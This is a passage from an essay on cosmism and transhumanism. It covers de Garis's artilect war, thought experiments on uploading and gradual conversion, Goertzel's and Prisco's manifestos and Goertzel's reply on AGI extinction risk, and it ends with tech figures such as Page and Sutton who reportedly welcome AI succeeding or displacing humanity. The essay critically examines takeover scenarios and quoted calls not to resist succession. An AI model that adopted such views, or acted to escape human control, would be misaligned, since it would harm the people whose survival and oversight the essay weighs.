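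### A grain of sugar in the brain

De Garis tried to show that they don't. He estimates in the draft that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. He asks readers to imagine a young mother who adds such a grain to her newborn baby's brain. The child looks the same, but it now spends about a trillionth of its capacity on human thoughts and the rest on artilect thoughts, "whatever they are". In effect, he writes, she has killed her baby and is left with an "artilect in human disguise".

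De Garis's later article *The Coming Artilect War* (2012) replaces the sugar with sand and adds older parents who feel they have lost their grown-up children after watching them convert. De Garis complains that transhumanists talk of augmenting humanity when the technology would "drown" it. By the same reasoning, an adult who took the grain would drown his former self.

The fraction depends on his assumptions about atoms. A cubic millimetre of sand contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms. If each one switched every femtosecond, the grain would process 8 × 10³⁴ bits a second, or 8 × 10¹⁸ times his figure for the brain. The baby's human share would then be far smaller than a trillionth.

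But the heat from a grain like that would kill the baby unless its circuits were almost perfectly reversible. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a surgeon could hardly let an implant give off more than one. At body temperature, one watt is enough to erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits a second, which is still more than 30,000 times de Garis's estimate for the brain. A realistic heat limit removes most of the orders of magnitude from his figure, but the human part would still be a very small share of the whole.

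But share of processing is a poor measure of who somebody is. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of a person's neurons, yet a few people are born without one. They tend to be clumsy and slow to learn to speak, but they have personalities and friends, and nobody thinks that most of the person is missing. A very small part can also direct the whole, as a captain steers a large container ship.

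It matters much more whether the grain has purposes of its own. De Garis assumes it would. He thinks an artilect inside a human body would soon feel frustrated and want a better carrier that could leave the planet. If so, the mother has put a second mind inside her child, and "killed" is only a slight exaggeration. But if the grain only helped the child remember, calculate and learn, the child would be very strange but still hers.

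The example is harder to answer for a baby than for an adult. A woman of forty has loves, habits and plans that could direct the extra capacity. A newborn has hardly any, so whoever designed the grain would decide most of what the child came to want, and the child can't consent. These are good reasons to forbid converting infants, but they don't apply to adult volunteers.

### Surviving in small steps

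Many people who would accept an implant would refuse a scan, because a scan seems to make a copy and leave the original to die. The LessWrong post *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* expresses doubt that the original person could ever wake up in the robot body, even if the copy had all the same memories and felt no break. Gradual conversion is supposed to avoid the problem because the person never jumps from one body to another.

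In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses a similar thought to argue that uploading can preserve a person. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with parts that work exactly the same way. After one month he is surely still Dave, and each later month changes no more than the first did, so he is still Dave after a hundred months, when nothing biological is left. Chalmers then argues that if Dave survives when the steps take months, he should also survive when they take minutes or seconds, which is hard to distinguish from uploading him with a scan that destroys the brain.

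Chalmers had argued earlier that consciousness would last through such a change. If it faded as Dave's neurons were replaced, he would at some stage have only dim experiences while sincerely insisting that the sunset was as red as ever. He would still say this because the new parts work the same way as the neurons and so produce the same words. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about his own mind. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but they usually have other impairments that help explain the mistake, and Dave has none.

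Making a change gradually doesn't guarantee that the person survives it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons replacing his cells a few at a time with copies of Greta Garbo's, until a replica of Garbo lay on the table. No single step seems to end his life, yet at the end he is gone. Dave's case supports survival better, because his memories and character stay the same throughout. But that sameness means his case doesn't help the Cyborgist very much, because she wants parts that work better than her original ones.

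Parfit's own account of survival is easier to reconcile with enhancement. He thought that what matters is the links between an earlier and a later self, such as memories, lasting traits, and intentions that the later self carries out. There can be many links or few, so survival is a matter of degree. On this view, adding to a mind does not by itself threaten survival. If a woman keeps everything she remembered and cared about and gains a million times as much, all her old links remain, so "drown" does not describe the change accurately.

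Upgrades endanger a person when they overwrite her original memories and traits. If each monthly upgrade replaced one per cent of those that remained, she would keep about 89 per cent after a year, but only about a quarter of one per cent after fifty years. An old man may also have little in common with himself at ten, but that change happens slowly and without anyone selling it to him.

Parfit also thought that if a scan left the original person with only days to live, their situation would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the copy would carry on their life. I doubt that many people in that position would feel comforted.

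Gradual conversion can produce the same puzzle. If the surgeons kept all the neurons they removed from Dave and reassembled them, two people would claim to be him, although nobody had jumped anywhere. The LessWrong post's distinction between converting and copying therefore seems to depend partly on what happens to the removed neurons.

### What the enhanced would leave behind

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that someone could survive a conversion and still lose most of what made her life worth living. He doesn't object to modest improvements, but he does object to radical enhancement, which he defines as raising abilities far beyond anything now possible for human beings. He thinks many experiences are valuable only to beings with roughly human abilities. For example, a mother may love playing chess with her daughter partly because neither knows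 how the game will end. After radical enhancement, the mother would know the likely course of the game from her daughter's first move.

Agar also bases an argument against uploading on Pascal's wager. Nobody can be certain that an upload would be conscious. If it isn't, the volunteer has given up his life for nothing. If it is, he gains less than he might think, because by then medicine will probably offer long and healthy lives to people who keep their brains. Agar concludes that uploading is a bad bet. That seems right for a healthy person, but someone dying of an untreatable illness has much less to lose.

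A Cyborgist can reply that people often outgrow pleasures, and that few adults miss their building blocks. But children grow up among adults who can show them what they have to look forward to. Nobody can do that for the mother, who knows what she would lose but can only guess what she would gain. Agar gives her a good reason to refuse the enhancement, but not to stop her neighbour from having it.

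De Garis would accept much of Agar's description. He too expects an artilect to have little interest in human concerns, and as a Cosmist he doesn't consider that a great loss. He objects to the Cyborgist's promise that people can have the artilects and keep the humans.

### Can a hybrid keep up?

Even people who convert successfully may fall behind machines that have no human part. Suppose that a share f of the time a task takes goes on things that only the biological brain may do, such as deciding what its owner wants, and that an implant does everything else s times as fast. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

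1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If f is one per cent and s is a million, the hybrid works about 100 times as fast as she did before. A pure machine that does everything a million times as fast as she did would be about 10,000 times as fast as the hybrid. To reach half the machine's speed, she would have to cut her own share of the work to about a millionth, which would leave her deciding almost nothing.

The human part is very slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, whether typing or playing a video game, although their senses take in around a billion bits a second.

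Something like this has already happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The programs then improved until a human partner added almost nothing.

An upload would escape the biological delay, because it could run as fast as its hardware allowed. Moravec still doubted that uploads could compete with AIs. In his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he compared a human mind among artificial ones to a person in a deep-sea diving suit among dolphins. The upload would waste effort simulating a body and turning everything it dealt with into sights and sounds. It could replace its clumsy parts with better ones, but he thought it would then be an AI and hardly human.

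Competition would therefore push people towards the kind of overwriting that destroys Parfit's links. People could stop halfway, but they would fall behind everyone who continued.

### Implants and brain maps by 2026

Merging with machines can spare people the choice only if it becomes possible before artilects are built, and brain technology is a long way behind. In January 2026 Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, said that 21 people had enrolled in trials of its 1,024-electrode implant. The first recipient, who is paralysed below the shoulders, learned to control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, a little slower than an able-bodied person with a mouse. Synchron, a rival whose device sits in a blood vessel, had implanted it in ten people. In 2023 two Californian research groups decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. These results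 are wonderful for people who could not move or speak, but restoring lost abilities is very different from giving a healthy person superhuman ones.

Maps and simulations of brains have grown quickly from a small start.

| Brain or part of a brain | Size | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm nervous system | 302 neurons | Wiring diagram, 1986 |
| Fruit fly brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 neurons | Wiring diagram, 2025 |
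| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 200,000 cells and 523 million connections | Wiring diagram, 2025 |
| Whole mouse cortex | About 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections | Detailed simulation, about thirty times slower than life, 2025 |
| Human brain | 86 billion neurons | Simulation with simplified neurons, 2024 |

The human simulation in the last row, by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, is the least like an upload. It has as many neurons as a human brain, but the team estimated the wiring from scans that can't show individual cells, so it contains nobody's memories.

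De Garis expected faster progress. *The Coming Artilect War* predicts a simulation of a whole rat brain within a decade and of a human brain a decade or two later. Henry Markram's work in Switzerland encouraged him. He believed it had established every connection in one small column of a rat's cortex, but Markram's team worked out most of those connections statistically.

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, it would take nearly two centuries to get from 1,024 electrodes to one for each neuron in a human brain. Complete wiring diagrams have grown from 302 neurons to about 166,000 in 39 years, doubling roughly every 4.3 years. If that rate continued, the first complete diagram of a human brain would come in about 2106, but this forecast uses only two data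 points and deserves even less trust than de Garis's graph of three wars. A useful implant may not need to reach every neuron, and somebody may find a much faster way to map brains.

In 2025 the research organisation METR found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Task lengths and electrodes are different things, so the two rates can't be compared directly, but AI is fairly clearly advancing faster, and its developers have got this far without scanning anyone's brain. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a summary of an interview posted in June 2026, reports that de Garis now treats AI systems almost as intellectual companions.

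AI could also speed up brain science, and software already does much of the work of tracing neurons through microscope images. But if the merger requires machines close to artilects, people will first have to build those machines and keep control of them, which is the problem the merger was supposed to avoid.

### The people who say no

According to Singularity Weblog, de Garis predicts that a sizable proportion of humanity will not accept being "cyborged". The evidence so far supports him. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 78 per cent of American adults said they would not want a brain chip that helped them process information better, and 20 per cent said they would.

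People might change their minds once their friends had converted and seemed happy. One of de Garis's eight ways of avoiding catastrophe is for conversion to become so attractive that no humans remain to be Terrans, and he found it harder to judge than most of the others. But even if only one person in a hundred refused, more than 80 million people would remain human.

His claim that everyone would have to change at the same rate is too strict. He is right that rich countries would probably convert sooner than poor ones, but people can live safely beside others who are far more powerful, as citizens of small countries often do. But the gap here would be much wider. If merged people doubled their abilities every year, someone who started ten years late would have about a thousandth of the abilities of those who started first, and someone who never started would fall further behind every year.

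De Garis also expected conversion to make the Terrans more paranoid, because they couldn't easily tell a Cyborg from a human at a distance, whereas an artilect in a box is recognizable. He thought the growing presence of Cyborgs would bring a Terran first strike closer.

Looking for hidden converts would endanger ordinary people too. Suppose one person in a thousand has secretly converted and a scanner is right 99 per cent of the time. Among a million people, it would identify 990 of the 1,000 converts and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so about ten in every eleven suspects would be ordinary humans. On the other hand, Terrans may find it hard to hate converted relatives they still see. De Garis allowed for something like this when he wrote that Terrans might object less to a scanned mind if its human part was still dominant.

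*The Coming Artilect War* reports Kurzweil's answer to the threat of war: the Terrans would quickly lose to a more intelligent opponent. That may reassure people who plan to convert, but it also gives everyone else a strong reason to want protection.

Even if most merged people were good, a single one might be able to wipe out unmodified humans. Suppose that each merged person has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ever trying to do so, and that any one of them could succeed alone. With a million merged people, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try. People who declined to merge would need defences that worked even against a much cleverer attacker, or other merged people who were willing and able to stop the attacker. Without either, there would have to be a limit on how powerful any one person could become.

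People who refuse implants would also need to be able to earn a living. If every employer demanded an implant, the right to refuse one would not be worth much.

Those who convert need safeguards as well. Each step should be small and, where possible, reversible, so that the person and her family can check that she still remembers and cares about them. She also has to control the hardware in her head. More than 350 blind people received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight, which stopped supporting the devices around 2020 when it ran short of money, leaving some recipients with failing implants that nobody would repair. Losing support in this way would be far worse for someone who kept most of her mind in the product.

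Enhancement and uploading don't help if a pure artilect arrives first and outpaces everybody. A Cyborgist who wants humanity to survive therefore has to support a limit on artilects until brain science catches up, which could take most of a century. Until then she is on the Terrans' side, although the Terrans in de Garis's 2008 paper count Cyborgists as Cosmists and plan to kill them.

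## The cosmist manifestos of Prisco and Goertzel, 2008 to 2026

Giulio Prisco and Ben Goertzel want people to be free to merge with machines or to stay as they are. They share de Garis's hope for godlike minds, but Goertzel values joy, growth and choice, while de Garis mostly values intelligence. Goertzel thinks some things matter more than humanity's survival, but he doesn't expect superhuman AI to force anyone to choose between them. That optimism is the weakest part of his position.

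### An order that met in World of Warcraft

Prisco, a former manager at the European Space Agency, helped launch the Order of Cosmic Engineers in June 2008. According to *Turing Church Timeline*, an online profile of the group that later replaced the Order, members held their first large meeting inside the game World of Warcraft, where they all appeared as characters from the Horde faction. The founders called the Order the world's first "UNreligion" because they did not want to believe anything on faith. Prisco wrote that he hoped to find meaning and transcendence through science, and wanted to build them if he didn't find them.

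Van Nedervelde (2008), presenting the Order that summer, said it would keep the wholesome social habits of religions and leave out the harmful ones. He quoted a prospectus in which members planned to fill the universe with "benign intelligence". They would create virtual worlds that people could live in permanently, go on to mind uploading, and eventually make new universes. They also meant to "deeply optimize our material universe" for computation. "Benign" presumably implies that the Earth and its people would be spared, but the list of milestones includes no rule about which matter to leave alone.

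The Order soon failed. In an interview in Goertzel's *The Turing Church and Open Source Religion* (2014), Prisco recalled that the members shared some loose ideas but could not agree on a detailed version. He therefore ran its successor, the Turing Church, like free software, so anyone may change the group's ideas or start a rival version without asking permission. The name combines those of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, two founders of computer science. Goertzel warned him that the splinter groups might all stay tiny, and compared them to the Gnostic sects of early Christianity, which lost out to the better organised Catholic Church. In August 2019 the Turing Church's Facebook group had 860 members.

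### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

The Order's most lasting product was a "mini-manifesto" that Prisco posted on its mailing list. Goertzel edited and slightly extended it into the Ten Cosmist Convictions. He credited them "mostly" to Prisco in *What Is Cosmism?*, the blog draft of his own book.

| Theme | What Prisco and Goertzel intend |
|---|---|
| Merging with technology | Some people remain human with far more options, and others grow into new forms of intelligence |
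| Sentient AI and uploading | Uploaded people live indefinitely, some in virtual worlds, and may merge with one another and with AIs |
| Spreading to the stars | Travellers roam the universe and merge with other species they meet |
| Remaking space and time | Intelligent life learns "spacetime engineering" and steers the development of the cosmos |
| Reviving the dead | Future science copies the dead into the future |
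| Society and ethics | Scarcity falls drastically, and new ethical systems spread joy, growth and freedom |

Prisco explained that "will" in these statements expresses an intention, not inevitability. This separates him from de Garis, who calls artilects humanity's destiny. But intentions, unlike predictions, can be morally objectionable. Four of the ten convictions begin with "We will", and most of the people whose future they concern have never heard of them.

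In one of the Convictions, Prisco and Goertzel warned that the creation of new minds might run "amok" and exhaust the resources of the cosmos. If an uploaded mind and all its copies each made one new copy a day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days, and doubling the available resources would postpone the shortage by only a day. They expected new systems of self-regulation to deal with this. Any such system would have to limit freedom by stopping some minds from copying themselves.

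### Aware rocks and joyful minds

Goertzel built his 2010 *Manifesto* on panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. He borrowed the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between a thing's sheer being and its relationships with other things. Goertzel identifies raw awareness with sheer being, so a rock has it as much as a person does. He thinks people differ from rocks in their relationships, because a human mind consists of a far more complex network of patterns.

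Goertzel considers panpsychism the only account of awareness that avoids complex contradictions, but it has a well-known difficulty. The psychologist William James pointed out in 1890 that a hundred separate feelings, however closely packed, do not add up to one further feeling that belongs to the whole. Goertzel would have to explain how the raw awareness in billions of brain cells becomes the experience of one person.

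Tsiolkovsky also believed that all matter can feel, and he concluded that imperfect creatures should make way for happier ones. Goertzel doesn't draw that conclusion. If raw awareness is the same in a pebble and a genius, it gives no reason to rank the genius higher. It also gives no reason to protect her, since killing her wouldn't reduce the amount of raw awareness in the world.

Goertzel's ethics therefore depends on three further values. Growth is the creation of new patterns from old ones while carrying the old ones forward. Joy is the feeling of separate things coming together. Choice means that individual minds make their own decisions, and Goertzel notes that it is the only one of the three that requires individuals.

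Intelligence is not on this list. Goertzel defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources. A machine could have that ability to a godlike degree, feel no joy and leave everyone else without choices. Such a machine would be a disaster by Goertzel's values, even though by de Garis's calculation it would be worth more than a trillion trillion people.

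The two views are closer if the machine is also joyful. Goertzel expects superhuman minds to feel more joy than humans can, and he sees intrinsic value in helping to create them. If joy can be summed across minds, enough of these minds could outweigh humanity as easily as de Garis's artilect does.

Goertzel's idea of growth partly guards against this. He writes that selves without continuity do not grow, but "vanish and are replaced". Exterminating humanity and building brilliant machines would therefore be replacement rather than growth, even if the machines were much happier. A Cosmist could answer, as Moravec might, that the machines would carry on human culture. Goertzel accepts that parts of a mind can live on in its children and works, but adds that the self does not survive that way.

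### When new minds want an inhabited planet

Suppose a trillion new minds want to turn the Earth into computers, and the last million humans refuse to leave. Judged by growth or total joy, the new minds should get the Earth. Only choice can protect the humans, and only if it is a limit on what minds may do to one another. The new minds would then have to go elsewhere. If choice is instead a quantity to increase, the new minds should still get the Earth, because a trillion minds can make more choices than a million.

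Goertzel leans towards treating each person's choice as a limit on the cosmist project. He opposes forcing anyone to become more than human, and thinks that most people will want to change but that the others deserve respect. But he also writes that people who remain human must not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others, and that some balancing will probably always be necessary. The last million humans do diminish the growth of the new minds, in the sense of occupying a planet the minds could use. If that counts against them, their right to stay human is worth very little. Goertzel needs a rule about who is entitled to what before the balancing begins.

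Goertzel had sketched a rule of this kind for human politics at nineteen. His *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (2010) describes a world of small city-states, each of which lives as it likes on its own land. A central government would stop them from invading one another or imprisoning people. He argues that this would be close to the best possible society if resources were abundant, because people who discovered a better system could adopt it in their own city-states.

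The last humans would have a secure home in such a world. But Goertzel notes that the scheme requires agents of roughly equal power, or very powerful ones willing to obey the central government. Superhuman minds would meet this condition only if they had already decided to respect weaker neighbours. Resources would also have to stay abundant, which is unlikely if minds can copy themselves every day.

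Goertzel's usual advice for such conflicts is to "obsolete the dilemma", meaning to change the situation so that nobody has to choose. Meat grown in a laboratory, for example, would let people eat meat without killing animals. In the case of the inhabited planet, the new minds could build their computers out of lifeless matter elsewhere. They would give up little by leaving the Earth alone, because it makes up only about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets. Even a weak preference for sparing humans could therefore be enough, though minds with no such preference would have no reason to give up the 0.2 per cent.

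The advice is good when the technology exists and everyone accepts it, but less helpful when people disagree about the technology itself. Goertzel hopes that early AIs will help researchers understand what superhuman AI would mean for people, but somebody has to decide whether those early AIs are safe to build.

### Whether he would trade humanity for better minds

Goertzel devotes a chapter of the *Manifesto* to the question "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?" He answers that cosmism encourages people to transform themselves and opposes abolishing them by force. But he does not consider humans uniquely important. If their persistence "violently contradicted higher, broader values", he writes, "then the values would win".

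Goertzel's view does rank something above human survival, but it differs from de Garis's. De Garis thinks never building an artilect would be worse than human extinction, even if people thrived without one. Goertzel prefers a world without humans only to a human world that is static, depressing and fascist. He is comparing two outcomes, and he doesn't endorse killing anyone to get from one to the other. Many people who love humanity might reluctantly agree with him if the fascism could never end.

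His values leave open the harder question of whether a contented human world is better than a far more joyful one without humans. Joy and growth favour the world without humans, and choice gives little reason to prefer the human one if humanity dies out because people stop having children.

Someone asked Goertzel whether he would stop working if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He replied that a path leading to massive destruction is "probably a suboptimal path" and that researchers could find a better one. His answer is more humane than de Garis's admission that his cold Cosmist side would push ahead, but it leaves open what Goertzel would do if there were no better path.

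Goertzel thinks it would be extremely hard to guarantee human well-being forever once superhuman AI exists. It seems more feasible to him to nearly guarantee a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to expand their minds gradually. That would suit Cyborgists who still want to merge despite the objections to it. He sympathizes with people who want to stay human, but he offers them no comparable assurance.

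### A risk without a number

In October 2010 Goertzel replied to critics who thought his research might kill everyone. He was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can transfer what it learns from one field to another at least as well as people can. Many of the critics followed the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was devoted to making such machines safe. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research there and was still an adviser. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the critics' view that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

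Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He wrote that he certainly did not want this to happen, and that he hoped the "good old fashioned human race" would continue for those who wished to belong to it. What he rejected was the claim that extinction is highly likely. He could find no careful argument for it, so he put one together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
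2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself so quickly that nobody can stop it.
4. If its makers have not proved it friendly, the result will probably not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history without disappearing. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible but could not estimate the odds, and he expected AGI to approach that stage gradually. He was also unsure how likely it was that a runaway AGI that only seemed friendly would turn out well.

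Goertzel gave no figure for the risk. His doubts that disaster is "highly likely" are compatible with a large risk, so they don't show that disaster is unlikely enough to accept. For example, someone with similar doubts might give even odds that runaway self-improvement will happen, and even odds that it will then go badly for humans. These are not Goertzel's numbers, but they imply a one in four chance of catastrophe.

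He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rely on current physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. Goertzel had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goal, but it would need far too much computing power. These criticisms are fair, but if he is right, people would have to build AGI without ever being sure it is safe.

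Goertzel proposed building weak machines first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they behave. That month he estimated that a team of 33 could build the artificial toddler in about five years for $25 million, but he did not have the money. Under his plan, once researchers had a theory of AGI ethics, humanity could decide whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technologies.

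The early part of this plan is sensible, because a badly behaved AI does less harm with a toddler's abilities than with godlike ones. But Goertzel also wrote that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, the pause he lists as an option will not really be available. An AGI Nanny might enforce a pause, but people would first have to trust a very powerful machine to watch over all of them.

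Some of Goertzel's critics had compared building AGI without certainty about the outcome to committing the Holocaust. He answered, half joking, that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. This is a better argument than de Garis's charge of deicide, because Goertzel's grandmother existed and could benefit.

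It still doesn't justify much haste. About 60 million people die each year, which is less than one per cent of the population. Even if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more of the people now living than would die during that year, provided the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

### Copying the dead into the future

Prisco agrees with everything in Goertzel's book but puts more weight on resurrection. In *Tales of the Turing Church*, he calls himself a follower of Fedorov but finds Fedorov's plan to reassemble the dead from their scattered particles naive. He expects future scientists to scan "the fabric of spacetime" for information about the dead and use it to make copies of them. He admits that his own ideas will probably look just as naive one day.

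The main obstacle is that information about most of the dead has scattered. Light that bounced off a woman in 1850 and escaped into space is now about 176 light years away, and nobody who sets out today can catch it. Prisco suggests that quantum entanglement, a correlation between distant particles, might one day connect every moment to every other. But physicists have proved that, under the known laws of quantum theory, entanglement alone cannot carry a message. He is therefore relying on undiscovered physics, as he more or less says when he allows thousands of years for the project.

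People who die now leave more data behind. In a 2010 letter, "Mind Uploading via Gmail", Prisco noted that his email account contained more than 20 gigabytes, some of it about himself. That is over fifty times what Minsky thought a person could memorise in a century of study. But much of an email account is other people's messages and attachments, and it leaves out whatever its owner never wrote down. Goertzel guesses that a copy built from writings and videos could capture someone's essence, but he considers this an inferior kind of uploading because it might not feel like a continuation of the same life.

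Prisco also uses the idea differently from Fedorov, who thought grief should move people to work and that nobody had a right to abstain. Prisco asks, "But why hurry?", because the dead will not notice the wait. He told Goertzel that people who learn to think his way stop fearing death and are no longer paralysed by grief. He expects "some versions" of himself to love some versions of the people he has lost. This may well console the bereaved, but Fedorov would probably have complained that it excuses them from the work.

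The hope that science will eventually revive everyone is a bad excuse for human extinction. A reckless Cosmist could use it to argue that extinction would be only an interruption, though Prisco does not. Whoever survived the extinction would have to be able to revive people and also want to, and machines that had just exterminated humanity would be unlikely to want to. Goertzel has no strong opinion on whether universal resurrection will happen, and he suspects that by the time it becomes possible, the desire to do it may be gone.

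Prisco's hope therefore depends on the character of whoever has the power. In IEET's *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism* (2015), the abstract of a talk he gave in New York, he suggests that advanced civilisations might raise love and compassion to the status of fundamental forces. That would solve the problem, but he gives no reason to expect power to make anyone loving.

### A Mormon transhumanist's reading

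In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) goes through the ten convictions one by one as a Mormon transhumanist. He accepts most of them and is most enthusiastic about reviving the dead. Mormon tradition already describes innumerable inhabited worlds and calls people "Gods in embryo". For what he calls practical and moral reasons, he also thinks that other civilisations have already merged with their technology and that evolution already takes place within somebody's intentions, though he doesn't claim all of it is intended.

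Cannon is more reserved about uploading. He points out that a mind always runs on something physical, so it can never leave matter behind. Mormons also regard having a body as a step towards godhood, and believe that the dead do not fully reach heaven until they have bodies again. Cannon prefers to speak of "enhanced" minds, which become less dependent on their old bodies without losing power over their present ones.

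He is also more worried than Prisco and Goertzel about what could go wrong. He expects humans to keep merging with technology, but only "barring global catastrophe", a condition missing from their text. He accepts that scarcity may ease but expects new kinds to appear, and he thinks no amount of progress will justify complacency. He notes that in Mormon teaching even the thousand years of paradise may end in a time of unprecedented evil.

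Cannon's best point is a warning that people who believe a prophesied catastrophe has to happen may help to bring it about. In the Bible, Jonah foretells the destruction of Nineveh, and the inhabitants escape it by changing their behaviour. De Garis's forecast of billions of deaths is likewise most useful if people respond to it as Jonah's listeners did.

### A disagreement between friends

Asked about Goertzel's book in a 2011 interview, de Garis said he and Goertzel had "essentially the same vision", in which humanity's destiny is to be the stepping stone to artilects. He said they differed over politics because he did not share Goertzel's optimism that the artilects would rise peacefully. De Garis expected a war that would kill billions.

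This account is partly true. In *Some Cosmist Principles*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that people will probably be able to build "gods" and may be able to become them. But calling humanity a stepping stone implies leaving it behind, and Goertzel wants to take along everyone who wishes to come and let the others stay human. The friends disagree about what humanity is for and whether there will be a war.

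Goertzel's hope for peace also rests on a doubtful assumption. He thinks conflicts between human survival and higher values are very unlikely, partly because humans will be too weak to get in the way of superhuman minds. De Garis expects the fighting to start earlier, while humans are still strong enough to stop the machines from being built. Superhuman minds may also be tempted to ignore people altogether if people are that weak.

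The two men returned to the subject in debates in March 2025 and March 2026. One question was whether alignment can last through many generations of machines that design their successors. Goertzel had doubted in 2010 that anyone could prove this in advance for a practical design. It might help if later generations of machines could notice a lapse and restore the old values, but people would have to survive every lapse. If there were ten lapses, each with an even chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving.

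They also discussed whether compassion in early AGI would make a difference. In 2010 Goertzel thought high intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage a mind from crushing others. He planned to teach an AGI human values through everyday contact, much as people teach a child. That plan doesn't require his guess about intelligence to be right, but the AGI would have to keep those values after becoming far cleverer than its teachers.

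Even lasting compassion, as Goertzel describes it, might not be enough. In the *Manifesto*, compassion involves one mind's patterns growing into unity with those of others, and he warns that the greatest possible compassion would dissolve the individual. A superhuman AI with this kind of compassion might want to absorb people who would rather be left alone, so it would also have to value their choice.

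The debates also considered whether a superintelligence might keep humans as people keep butterflies. Hardly anyone wishes butterflies harm, and many people plant flowers for them. Yet Collin Edwards and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2025 that butterfly numbers in the contiguous United States fell by 22 per cent between 2000 and 2020, with habitat loss, pesticides and climate change among the likely causes. Butterflies in a well-run butterfly house are safer because their keepers control the temperature and food. Humans might survive for a very long time under similar care, but they would lose Goertzel's value of choice, because the keepers would decide how many humans there were and where they could go.

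## Similar claims by technology leaders and AI researchers since 2013

Several prominent people in AI have said machines may, or should, take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence. They don't call themselves Cosmists, and nobody has shown that they took the idea from de Garis or the Russian cosmists. Most accept that humans will lose control. Fewer have said they would accept human extinction, and none is known to have repeated de Garis's claim that never building an artilect would be worse than extinction.

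| Who | What he values | Human extinction | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page, co-founder of Google | Digital life and the "best minds" | Acceptable if AI survives, according to Elon Musk | Recommends it, according to others |
| Richard Sutton, AI researcher | Intelligence and design | Acceptable if humans were holding the universe back | Predicts and welcomes it |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Complexity | Expects AIs to lose interest in people, not to kill them | Predicts it and takes pride in it |
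| Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism | Intelligence, growth and energy use | Does not discuss it in the founding text | Recommends it |
| Daniel Faggella, AI market researcher | Conscious experience and new kinds of value | Opposes destroying people but is open to their replacement | Recommends it if the successor is worthy |

### What Page is supposed to have said

Page's views are known only through other people. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page, arguing with Musk, passionately defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. According to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page thought restraining digital minds would be wrong and wanted to let the best minds win.

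Musk gave a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk also said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he testified that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived.

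The accounts disagree about the date. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, citing Tegmark, places it at Musk's 2015 party, and Musk told the court about a meeting that year. Slashdot's introduction to the Journal's extracts gives 2017, which may have been confused with the year Tegmark's book came out. The two men may have had the argument more than once.

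More importantly, the accounts differ on whether Page accepted human extinction. In Tegmark's account, Page could have expected people to live on alongside digital minds. The claim that he accepted extinction comes largely from Musk, who was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and had a reason to make Google sound dangerous. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) says Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense", but this is also second-hand. Page may also have made such remarks to provoke his friends at parties. There is fairly good evidence that he welcomed digital successors, but much weaker evidence that he would let them replace everyone.

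### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton's views are much better documented, because he states them in public. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In a July 2023 talk, Jacobin reports, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He also argued that year that giving advanced AI agents autonomy might one day be desirable and even necessary, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*

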